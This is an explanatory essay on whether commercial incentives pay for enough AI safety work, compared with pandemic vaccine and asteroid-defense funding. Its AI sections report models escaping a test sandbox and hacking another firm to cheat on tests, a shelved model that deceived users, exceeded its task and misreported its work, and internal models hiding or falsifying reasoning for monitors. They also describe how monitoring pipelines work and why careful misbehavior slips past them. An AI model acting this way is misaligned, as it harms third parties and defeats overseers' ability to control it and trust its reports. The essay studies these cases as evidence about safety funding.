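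The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, which the company valued at roughly $130 billion. The foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and "AI resilience", meaning protection against harms AI may cause. It set no fixed split between the two and no timetable. If half went to resilience over ten years, the foundation would spend $1.25 billion a year on it, more than Coefficient Giving's entire AI budget. However, resilience is broader than safety research and includes work such as improving cybersecurity for hospitals and power grids.

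Anthropic recently made a similar gift, contributing 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's list of costly decisions. That stake is worth $5 billion for every $100 billion that Anthropic is worth. Public benefit covers many causes besides AI safety, so the fund's size is a poor guide to how much safety research it will support.

Money of this kind depends on the success of the companies whose products create the danger. When their shares rise, the foundations can give more, which gives some support to the view that growth will pay for safety. But a foundation that holds most of its wealth in one AI company also loses money if that company slows down. It may fund technical research generously and still find it awkward to fund people who argue for strict limits on development. It would also have to sell shares or borrow against them to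 make grants, so a fall in AI stocks could cut its budget just when companies were also trying to save money.

### Government institutes and public compute

Governments have set up institutes to test advanced models and study their risks. The best funded is probably the UK AI Security Institute, which had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Anthropic spent more than £66 million on compute every day in the third quarter of 2026. Elsewhere, the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

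The British institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft were among those that added money, and Amazon's cloud business contributed computing time. The program is valuable to academics, who can run new kinds of experiments with a few hundred chips, but its whole budget would cover about a week or two of Anthropic's safety research.

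Researchers can also apply for time on public supercomputers. Britain's largest machine for AI, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. That is about a tenth as many as the low estimate for Anthropic's safety research, and scientists in medicine, climate and many other fields share the machine. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which offers researchers computing time from public laboratories and private companies. Its first call for projects was for work on safe and trustworthy AI, but the program has since supported many other kinds of research.

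More public compute would help most with research on models that anyone can download. Some of the most important questions, such as whether a new model hides its abilities during tests, concern models that only their developers can run. To answer these, outside researchers need the developer's permission to study the model closely, and often the developer's staff and hardware as well. A government that bought a large supercomputer for safety research would still have to negotiate or legislate for access.

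## Whether commercial incentives buy the right kind of safety

A large safety budget lowers catastrophic risk only if it pays for the right work. The commercial argument is that research into the failures customers complain about also prevents catastrophic ones. Suppose companies fix 90 percent of the flaws that customers will pay them to fix. If those flaws account for 80 percent of catastrophic risk, 28 percent of the risk remains, but if they account for only 30 percent, 73 percent remains. People who expect growth and commerce to pay for safety are therefore assuming a larger overlap between the flaws customers will pay to fix and the flaws that could cause a catastrophe than people who expect underfunding.

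### Who gains from safety work

Customers pay for reliable, obedient AI, such as an agent that does only what they asked and honestly reports what it did. In the earlier example, halving a failure rate of one task in a thousand was worth $25 million. The next halving is worth $12.5 million and the one after that $6.25 million, because each prevents half as many failures as the last. If each halving costs $10 million, a profit-seeking company stops after two, at a failure rate of one in 4,000. Customers can tolerate that rate when a failure means a ruined database, but it would be far too high if the same flaw could let a much more powerful model escape its developer's control.

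Safeguards against misuse mostly protect people who are not customers. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons does nothing for most subscribers, and it annoys biologists when it refuses legitimate questions. The company gains by avoiding scandals, lawsuits and stricter laws. OpenAI, for example, advertises in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) much better than its predecessors. A profit-seeking company would fund such work until further improvement no longer protected its reputation, and it might settle for a filter about as good as its rivals'. An attacker could then use whichever company's model had the weakest filter.

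Work on rare or future dangers has no obvious buyer. One example is research into how to tell whether a model much smarter than people is hiding its aims. Today's customers don't have this problem, and a solution would be a public good. A profit-seeking company would still fund a little of this work, because some of the best researchers want to do it and later products may need the results. But it would have no commercial reason to fund the work in proportion to the danger.

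Some research belongs under more than one of these headings. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the method made chatbots useful enough to sell. This supports the commercial argument because a safety technique earned back many times what it cost. But a model trained to get high ratings may also learn to hide what raters would dislike, and customers have little reason to pay for research into a fault they can't see.

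### What company research covers and neglects

One way to test these predictions is to look at which safety topics companies publish on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches, and considered what incentives the companies had to pursue each one. It identified three areas with few or no papers where it didn't expect the incentives to grow much:

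- multi-agent safety, which deals with dangers from AI systems interacting with one another
- "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how it happens
- safety by design, which looks for new ways of building AI that would make it inherently safer

The forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms. In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. Multi-agent safety has also become harder for companies to ignore, but that change in incentives came after OpenAI's agents worked together to attack another company in July 2026.

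*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI research by companies and universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to how models behave in use, for instance in health care and finance. Alignment is the topic most closely connected to loss of control, but much alignment research is about training models to follow instructions, which customers also want. A paper's topic is therefore weak evidence about whether the work would have paid for itself, and the companies' focus on alignment does not necessarily contradict the prediction that they neglect the gravest dangers.

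Company papers were also much more likely than academic ones to be among the most cited 1 percent, even after allowing for their subject. If other researchers follow the companies' lead, commercial priorities may shape the whole field, including work that philanthropists and governments pay for.

A similar problem affects the tests that companies use to show progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks tracked general capability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the benchmarks tracked it closely and also rose with training compute. If the correlation between a safety test and general capability is 0.9, differences in capability account for 81 percent of the variation in safety scores. A company could then train a larger model, do no safety research, and still report a higher safety score.

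A supporter of the commercial argument could welcome this result, because it means that developers get some kinds of safety just by improving their products. That is probably true of mistakes a model makes out of ignorance. It is much less likely to be true of deception, since a more capable model is better at deceiving people if it has any reason to. The study's benchmarks are more than two years old, so they show how a safety score can mislead but not how well current tests work.

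### How OpenAI responded to an escape

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when they got out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to cheat on their tests. On August 7, OpenAI found it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

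On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and error, rewarding it for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

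OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

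OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers. If a quarter of the company's compute went to monitored inference, the monitoring would add 5 percent to its total compute. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the added 5 percent would cost $2.5 billion. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

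These steps are good evidence that a company will pay for safety without a law requiring it. OpenAI had selfish reasons to act, since an agent that breaks into another firm can lead to lawsuits and scare off business customers, and it might attack OpenAI's own systems next. Because the monitoring looks for unauthorized access and attempts to defeat safeguards, it should also help guard against a loss of control. Customers never see a training run, so these steps did more than improve a product.

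The timing is less encouraging. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models could use tools. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at most 0.03 percent of its expected compute spending for the year. The delays to research presumably cost far more. Two days after the announcement, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, quoted the company's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying that it was "very far from everything running back to normal." But one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for slowing down was the result of its own tests on Astra, so it did not always wait for someone to be harmed before acting.

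Anthropic followed a similar course. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily stopped some advanced training too.

### A model that OpenAI would not sell

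In late September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users. She also described high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

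The commercial argument predicts this decision. Businesses would soon have noticed an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done, and some would have stopped paying for it. The same faults would be extremely dangerous in a much more capable model, so in this case protecting customers and reducing catastrophic risk required the same work.

Earlier that month, however, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though its tests showed that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Customers can't easily notice this flaw, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to detect a model that hides its intentions. The two decisions fit the prediction that companies act most firmly on flaws their customers can see.

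Two releases are too few to establish a pattern, though. OpenAI had added other protections for GPT-6 Astra, including stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model did, and an alignment test it had to pass before employees could use it. The company may have judged that these protections made up for the loss, and that no similar ones could make up for the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment

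Anthropic once promised to pause development even if its rivals did not. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral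 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The race models predict that companies will behave this way, but Anthropic's reasoning isn't necessarily selfish. A planner who controlled only one company might also refuse to stop if stopping would mainly hand the lead to a more careless rival. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a comparable model. It also commits Anthropic to delay if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has good safety measures, in which case it must match those measures. Neither commitment covers a close race against even one careless rival, where a promise to pause would matter most.

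Anthropic did keep some safeguards. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the old one had pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it had managed to introduce alone and at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the old one. More capable models would have required much more expensive measures. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which concluded that security that could stop the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. Voluntary safety measures therefore went well beyond what customers were asking for, but Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to pay for the most expensive ones.

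Anthropic has replaced the promise with public safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. The policy concedes that such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities," which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety always pays for itself. Public goals may still embarrass a company into acting, but Anthropic can change them, and it issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

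The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the dropped commitment in a list of Anthropic's conduct that seemed to contradict its warnings about AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues that a responsible company can raise standards for the whole industry, and that it has much more influence if it is among the leaders. This argument gives Anthropic a reason to spend more on safety than its customers want. But it also gives the company a reason not to fall behind, so it supports caution only as long as Anthropic can keep its place among the leaders.

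Investors can push in the same direction. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI, according to reporting by The Information that Axios cites in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### Models that customers never use

Customers cannot reject a model that a company has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The article is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models.

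Some employees have suggested keeping the strongest models for internal use. That would protect customers from a faulty product, and a company could still profit by using the model for research. But an internal model may have access to the company's code, its chips and the training of its successors. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The argument that commercial incentives will produce enough safety work is weakest for AI agents that a company uses internally. If an agent sold to customers lies about its work, they complain and revenue falls, but no customer finds out when an internal agent lies, and the company may see only that its research is going faster. The company has a strong interest in catching an agent that ruins experiments, but less interest in spending months to rule out a small chance that the agent is quietly sabotaging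 the next model.

Employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. The employees are anonymous, and both companies can point to decisions that cost them money. OpenAI has adopted requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Still, the employees know more about the models than customers or investors do, so their doubts are a reason not to treat strong sales as evidence of safety.

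### Learning from incidents

Much of the evidence that incentives work comes from companies that acted after something had gone wrong. Many industries have become safer this way. Airlines, for instance, learned a great deal from investigating crashes. Each crash killed a limited number of people, and investigators could study the wreckage afterward.

Whether AI companies can do the same depends on how often an incident turns into a catastrophe. Suppose a company needs 20 incidents to learn how to prevent a kind of failure. If one incident in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe while it learns is about 2 percent. If one in 20 does, the chance is 64 percent. More capable models can do more damage before anyone stops them, which raises the share of incidents that become catastrophes.

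The July attack was a fairly useful warning because the agents evaded containment, which a model would also have to do to escape human control permanently. Companies that learn to prevent such escapes will probably reduce the larger danger too. But they can learn only from the misbehavior they detect, and according to Mills's sources, researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

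Suppose models misbehave clumsily 100 times and carefully 10 times. Monitors catch 90 percent of the clumsy cases but only 10 percent of the careful ones, and engineers prevent the caught cases from recurring. In the next round, there are 10 clumsy cases and 9 careful ones. The number of caught cases falls from 91 to about 10, so the company seems to have cut misbehavior by 89 percent, but careful misbehavior, the more dangerous kind, has fallen by only 10 percent.

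Companies can study risks before real incidents occur by testing models in simulated settings, or by training small models to deceive and checking whether their monitors detect it. Researchers could use these methods to learn about a catastrophe that would allow no second try. But the commercial reward is smallest for work on rare and future dangers, and a company that does this work well may delay its product and have no other result to show customers.

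In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. The proposal is based on the safety case, a structured argument about risk that other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal to work toward, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. The proposal would make companies look for dangers that have not yet caused an incident. But as long as compliance is voluntary, the company that wants to continue the run also decides whether the argument for its safety is good enough.

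## The funding record of pandemic preparedness

Governments and scientists knew long before Covid-19 that a new virus could kill millions of people, as influenza had in 1918. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture lists SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika as more recent warnings. Vaccines are also a product that drug companies can sell, unlike most protection against catastrophe. Pandemic vaccines are therefore a favorable case for the market, and their history shows what companies and governments pay for before a disaster.

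### Why a vaccine may have no buyer

A company that develops a vaccine against a virus that isn't spreading has almost nobody to sell it to unless a pandemic starts, which could take decades or never happen. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 at about 1 percent a year. They also note that 70 percent of vaccine programs failed in clinical trials over the previous two decades.

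If a pandemic comes, the company can't charge what its vaccine is worth. Many people find it repugnant to profit from a pandemic, so governments face pressure to keep prices low. Each vaccinated person may also protect others from infection and helps businesses stay open, but has no reason to pay for those benefits, even though they are part of the total benefit in Samuelson's condition.

Even for ordinary diseases, a company can earn more by selling a treatment to sick people than by selling them a vaccine beforehand, as Glennerster, Che and colleagues point out in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*. Suppose a disease does $1,000 of harm to anyone who catches it. Of 1,000 people, 900 have a 1 percent risk of catching it and 100 have a 20 percent risk. A company with a perfect cure can expect 29 patients and charge each $1,000, taking in $29,000. A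 company with a perfect vaccine can charge everyone $10 and take in $10,000, or charge $200 and take in $20,000 from the people at high risk. The vaccine does at least as much good as the cure but earns less, because healthy people differ in how much they expect to need it.

Private investors unintentionally paid for some of the preparation. Before 2020, they put large sums into BioNTech and Moderna, which hoped to use messenger RNA (mRNA) against cancer and other diseases. The technology led to two of the first Covid-19 vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it. These investments support the commercial argument about AI safety. But the investors had no reason to pay for spare factories, and a shortage of manufacturing capacity was the main cause of delay.

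### What vaccine capacity was worth

In early 2021, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues estimated the value of capacity to make 3 billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine a year (a course is all the doses one person needs) in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*. They assumed that the pandemic was doing $1 trillion of harm a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for damage to health and education. On that assumption, the capacity was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per course of annual capacity.

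Manufacturers charged between $6 and $40 a course. Even if each unit of capacity supplied two courses over the two years the estimate covers, it would bring in at most $80, or 1.4 percent of its value to the world.

But $5,800 is an average, and a company or government deciding whether to build more capacity needs to know the value of the next unit. Each additional unit is worth less than the one before, partly because vaccinating a small number of vulnerable people brings many of the health benefits.

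| Yearly capacity, billions of courses | Benefit to the world | Months to vaccinate 70 percent of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.5 trillion | 66 |
| 2 | $15.0 trillion | 34 |
| 3 | $17.4 trillion | 23 |
| 4 | $18.8 trillion | 18 |
| 5 | $19.7 trillion | 14 |

These figures assume that half the capacity was ready in January 2021 and the rest in April. When Castillo and colleagues wrote, starting to expand capacity from three billion to four billion courses would have been worth $989 billion if the new capacity was ready by April, or $576 billion if by July. That is $576 to $989 per course, far below the average of $5,800 but at least 14 times the highest price. Companies therefore had too little reason to expand even in the middle of the pandemic.

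Governments could have closed this gap by paying more, and they had the money. Castillo and colleagues cite an estimate that governments were spending $1.5 trillion a month on economic support. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), Alex Tabarrok, a co-author of the study, put their vaccine spending at perhaps $20 billion, about what they spent on economic support every ten hours.

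### What it would cost to prepare

Companies can add only so much vaccine production capacity during a pandemic, because they all need the same scarce equipment and ingredients at once. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimate that building more capacity beforehand would cost $60 billion at the start and about $5 billion a year to replace the 8 percent that wears out annually. Together with what companies could add during a pandemic, this would be enough to vaccinate 70 percent of the world's population within six months, about seven months sooner than if the world waited for the pandemic before building.

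The program's expected net gain is $504 billion. The gain is this large because expected losses from pandemics are about $712 billion a year, averaged over years with and without one. Deaths account for 73 percent of these losses. If pandemics were half as likely as the model assumes, the gain would still be $293 billion. The program would stop being worthwhile only if pandemics were at least 20 times less likely.

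The program depends on the reserve factories working when they are needed. Emergent BioSolutions, an American manufacturer with a contract to keep capacity in reserve, failed to supply Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine as planned because of contamination at its plant. Glennerster and colleagues propose reducing this risk by having reserve factories make other vaccines between pandemics.

Free-riding is a weaker excuse for neglecting pandemic preparedness than for neglecting extinction risk. A country that builds vaccine capacity in advance also helps others, because it competes less for supplies during a pandemic and can later make vaccines for them, but it can vaccinate its own people first. Even if no other country took part, the United States would gain an expected $61 billion, or $183 per person, from its own program, and Brazil would gain $15 billion.

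Some governments have acted on this reasoning. In 2022, Germany paid five manufacturers to keep vaccine production capacity ready. Elsewhere, companies were reportedly already closing mRNA plants because demand for Covid-19 vaccines had fallen. Even at peak capacity, the world's mRNA plants would have needed more than a year and a half to make enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world's population. When a country neglects an investment whose benefits to that country alone would exceed the cost, the problem is political as well as one of free-riding, because voters rarely reward prevention.

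Preparation also includes laboratories, trained health workers and systems for detecting outbreaks, which many poor countries can't afford. In 2021, the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* called for an additional $15 billion a year in international funding, which it described as the "absolute minimum". It proposed putting $10 billion of that through a new fund, with each country paying a share agreed in advance.

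Governments created a fund in November 2022, but it relies on voluntary pledges. By June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). The $10 billion a year that the panel wanted would have come to about $36 billion by then, roughly twelve times as much.

The Pandemic Fund points out that its first $1.4 billion in grants brought in another $10.1 billion, with $4.0 billion from the recipient countries' own budgets and $6.1 billion from international partners. Even if all the partners' money was new, that money and the grants come to about $2 billion for each year of the fund's existence, far below $15 billion. Some of the partners' money was probably not new, since development banks and aid agencies were already paying for health projects.

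### Panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which money arrives during an outbreak and disappears once people feel safe. Work on coronavirus vaccines followed this pattern after SARS, which killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The outbreak ended before any vaccine was ready, and funders lost interest. A Houston team led by Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but couldn't find anyone to pay for the trials. The vaccine might not have worked against Covid-19, which comes from a different coronavirus, but researchers would have learned from the trials how people respond to a vaccine of this kind.

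Despite the general neglect of pandemic preparedness, the US National Institutes of Health kept funding research on coronaviruses and mRNA that helped companies design Covid-19 vaccines within weeks. Governments were less willing to pay for things useful only in an emergency. According to Leigh, many rich countries entered 2020 without enough protective equipment or testing capacity.

Money then arrived quickly. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program, paid companies to develop vaccines and build factories at the same time. It was unusually ambitious, but Glennerster and colleagues cite a model in which the average rich country should have backed about 18 candidate vaccines, three times as many as Warp Speed funded. Covid-19 vaccines still prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year of use. But this late spending could not help people who had already died, and the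 United States had meanwhile lost nearly 4 percent of its output, the figure that Jones compares with spending on AI risk.

Funding soon declined again. The Pandemic Fund raised $2 billion in its first year and then asked for $2 billion more, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund eyes $2B funding target to kick-start new strategic plan*. By November 2024, it had secured $982 million of the second amount, Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reports. These sums add up to nearly $3 billion, the same total the fund reported in June 2026, so it seems to have attracted few new pledges in between.

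The United States also canceled contracts. In May 2025, its health department revoked a nearly $600 million agreement for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reports that in August the department ended 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million and said it would start no new ones. The department also rejected proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025).

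The department's stated reason was that mRNA vaccines don't work against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and influenza, and it said it would support other kinds of vaccine instead. It was therefore rejecting a technology rather than losing interest in pandemics. Covid-19 vaccines were worse at stopping infection than health officials had hoped, but they prevented so many deaths that it is hard to argue they don't work. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan would keep capacity for several technologies because nobody knows which will suit the next virus. They consider mRNA especially useful because companies can probably expand its production faster.

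World leaders again promised to prepare for pandemics at the United Nations on September 25, 2026, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026). A draft of their declaration, circulated by the United Nations (2026) in July, described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". The Pandemic Fund awarded about $500 million to 20 projects in February, and Britain promised up to £100 million to an international organization that develops vaccines against epidemic diseases. But Cullinan (2026), in *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly*, cites a projection that health aid as a whole is likely to be more than 25 percent lower in 2030 than in 2024.

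### How a promise to buy changes a company's decision

Companies can work very fast once they have a buyer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorized the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. Manufacturers normally wait for approval before building large factories, which delays mass vaccination by at least six months. In 2020, they built earlier because governments took on much of the risk. Pfizer turned down American government money for development but accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if its vaccine succeeded.

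The same method can work before an outbreak. Suppose a company could spend $500 million to develop a vaccine that has a 30 percent chance of success. The virus has a 10 percent chance of causing a large outbreak while the vaccine is on the market. If it does, the company can sell 200 million courses for $20 more than each costs to make, which brings in $4 billion. Its expected profit is

0.3 × 0.1 × $4 billion − $500 million = −$380 million,

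so it doesn't develop the vaccine. Now suppose a government promises to buy 100 million courses at the same price as soon as regulators approve the vaccine, whether or not there is an outbreak. The company earns $2 billion from the government if the vaccine succeeds, and another $2 billion from other buyers if an outbreak follows:

0.3 × ($2 billion + 0.1 × $2 billion) − $500 million = $160 million.

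The project is now worth starting. If a course costs $5 to make, the government pays $2.5 billion if the vaccine succeeds and nothing if it fails, so its expected cost is $750 million. There is a 3 percent chance that the vaccine succeeds and an outbreak follows, so the promise is worth its cost if having the vaccine ready would then prevent at least $25 billion of harm. Castillo and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 did that much harm in less than a day.

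The company also has to believe the government's promise to pay. In this example, it expects to lose money if it thinks the chance of payment is below about 70 percent. After a government cancels contracts, as the United States did in 2025, other companies may ask for a higher price or for money up front.

Governments and charities have used such promises outside emergencies too. In an advance market commitment, funders promise to pay a set price for a product that meets their requirements. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Manufacturers expanded production, and the program has helped vaccinate more than 150 million children in poor countries. But pneumococcus kills many children every year, and the vaccines were already at a late stage of development. The program helped pay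 for vaccines that families and governments were too poor to buy, which is an easier problem than funding vaccines against a disease that may never spread.

American purchases for biodefense come closer to that case. Under Project BioShield, which began in 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax and smallpox. Almost nobody else would buy a new smallpox vaccine, because the last natural case was in the 1970s. The program helped pay for one, which also protects against mpox, a related disease. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, the United States had a suitable vaccine but only about 2,400 usable doses, because it had let some 20 million expire without replacing them.

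A purchase promise also helps mainly those who can afford to make one. Rich countries ordered Covid-19 vaccines early and received them first. Nine months after regulators approved the vaccines, less than 8 percent of people in Africa had been able to get vaccinated. Poorer countries and the international program that bought for them couldn't commit money until they had it, and by then other buyers were ahead in the queue.

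Governments could try to create a market for AI safety research in the same way, but they would first have to specify what they wanted to buy. A trial can show whether a vaccine protects people, but researchers have no agreed test of whether a method would control a model much smarter than people. Glennerster, Che and colleagues recommend direct grants for research whose results are hard to specify in advance. Promises to buy might still suit narrower products, such as a tool that finds hidden objectives that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

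Direct grants would leave AI safety exposed to the same funding cycle as pandemic preparedness, unless governments set the money aside for many years, as Congress did for BioShield. A late surge of spending might also help less than it did in 2020. Most people had not yet caught Covid-19 when the vaccines arrived, so the vaccines could still save many lives. If people lost control of a powerful AI model, there might be no time to fund the missing research.

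## The funding record of planetary defense

Planetary defense, the work of finding and deflecting dangerous asteroids, is close to a pure public good. A spacecraft that pushes an asteroid off course protects everyone in the asteroid's path, whether or not they helped pay, so companies cannot sell this protection as vaccine makers can sell vaccines once an outbreak begins. The problem is also unusually simple, because astronomers can estimate the danger by counting asteroids, and engineers have tested a way to deflect them. If governments reliably pay for protection that markets neglect, they should be paying for planetary defense.

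### The danger by size

In 2013, an 18-meter asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). One about 55 meters across flattened 2,000 square kilometers of Siberian forest in 1908. A direct hit from another that size could destroy a large city, and by 2014 astronomers had found only 565 of about 363,000 such asteroids, according to Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*.

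About 1,000 hazardous asteroids are more than a kilometer wide. Dagle, in *NASA’s Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut*, writes that a hit from one would probably cause extinctions. That may overstate the danger, since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was about ten times as wide, but the disaster would still be worldwide.

| Diameter | Rough time between hits | Likely effect | Share found |
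|---|---|---|---|
| 18 meters | Several decades | Broken windows and injuries across a city | Very small |
| 55 meters | 1,000 years | Destruction of a city, if it hit one | 0.2 percent (2014) |
| 140 meters or more | 20,000 years | Devastation of a region | 45 percent (2025) |
| 1 kilometer or more | 700,000 years | Worldwide disaster | Nearly all (2010) |

The times between hits are round numbers, but they allow an illustrative calculation. NASA, the US space agency, is building a telescope called NEO Surveyor for about $1.6 billion. It should help raise the share of 140-meter asteroids that astronomers have found from 45 to 90 percent. Suppose an asteroid of this kind kills a million people on average, allowing for the many that would fall in the sea. The chance of a hit in the next century is 0.5 percent, and there is a 45 percent chance that the asteroid is one the new search would add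 to the catalog. Suppose also that engineers could deflect any asteroid they knew about. If American lives count for $10 million and others for $1 million, as in the earlier example, the average is about $1.4 million, and the search prevents an expected loss of

0.005 × 0.45 × 1,000,000 × $1.4 million = $3.15 billion.

That is about twice the cost of the telescope. But the deaths would occur at an unknown time in the next hundred years, and discounting at 3 percent a year cuts the benefit to about $1 billion. Americans make up 4 percent of the world's population, so the United States alone would gain about $900 million even without discounting. The telescope is therefore a reasonable investment for the world but, on these numbers, a poor one for the United States, which is paying for it. A death toll twice as high would double all the benefits.

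The larger asteroids matter far more. If one hits every 700,000 years and kills a billion people, that averages about 1,400 deaths a year, compared with 50 for the smaller ones.

### The 1998 and 2005 survey goals

Congress first targeted large objects, telling NASA in 1998 to find 90 percent of the asteroids and comets at least a kilometer wide within ten years. NASA succeeded, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. The search cost only $3 million to $5 million a year. None of the large asteroids that astronomers have found is on course to hit Earth in the next century, so the survey removed most of the estimated danger without anyone having to deflect an asteroid.

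In 2005, Congress set a second goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020, but it did not specify any money for the work. For the next five years, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) points out that this was less than NASA headquarters employees spent on travel. NASA had found 24 percent of these asteroids by September 2014 and about 45 percent by April 2025. At that pace, it would reach 90 percent in about 2048.

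### Why the budget grew

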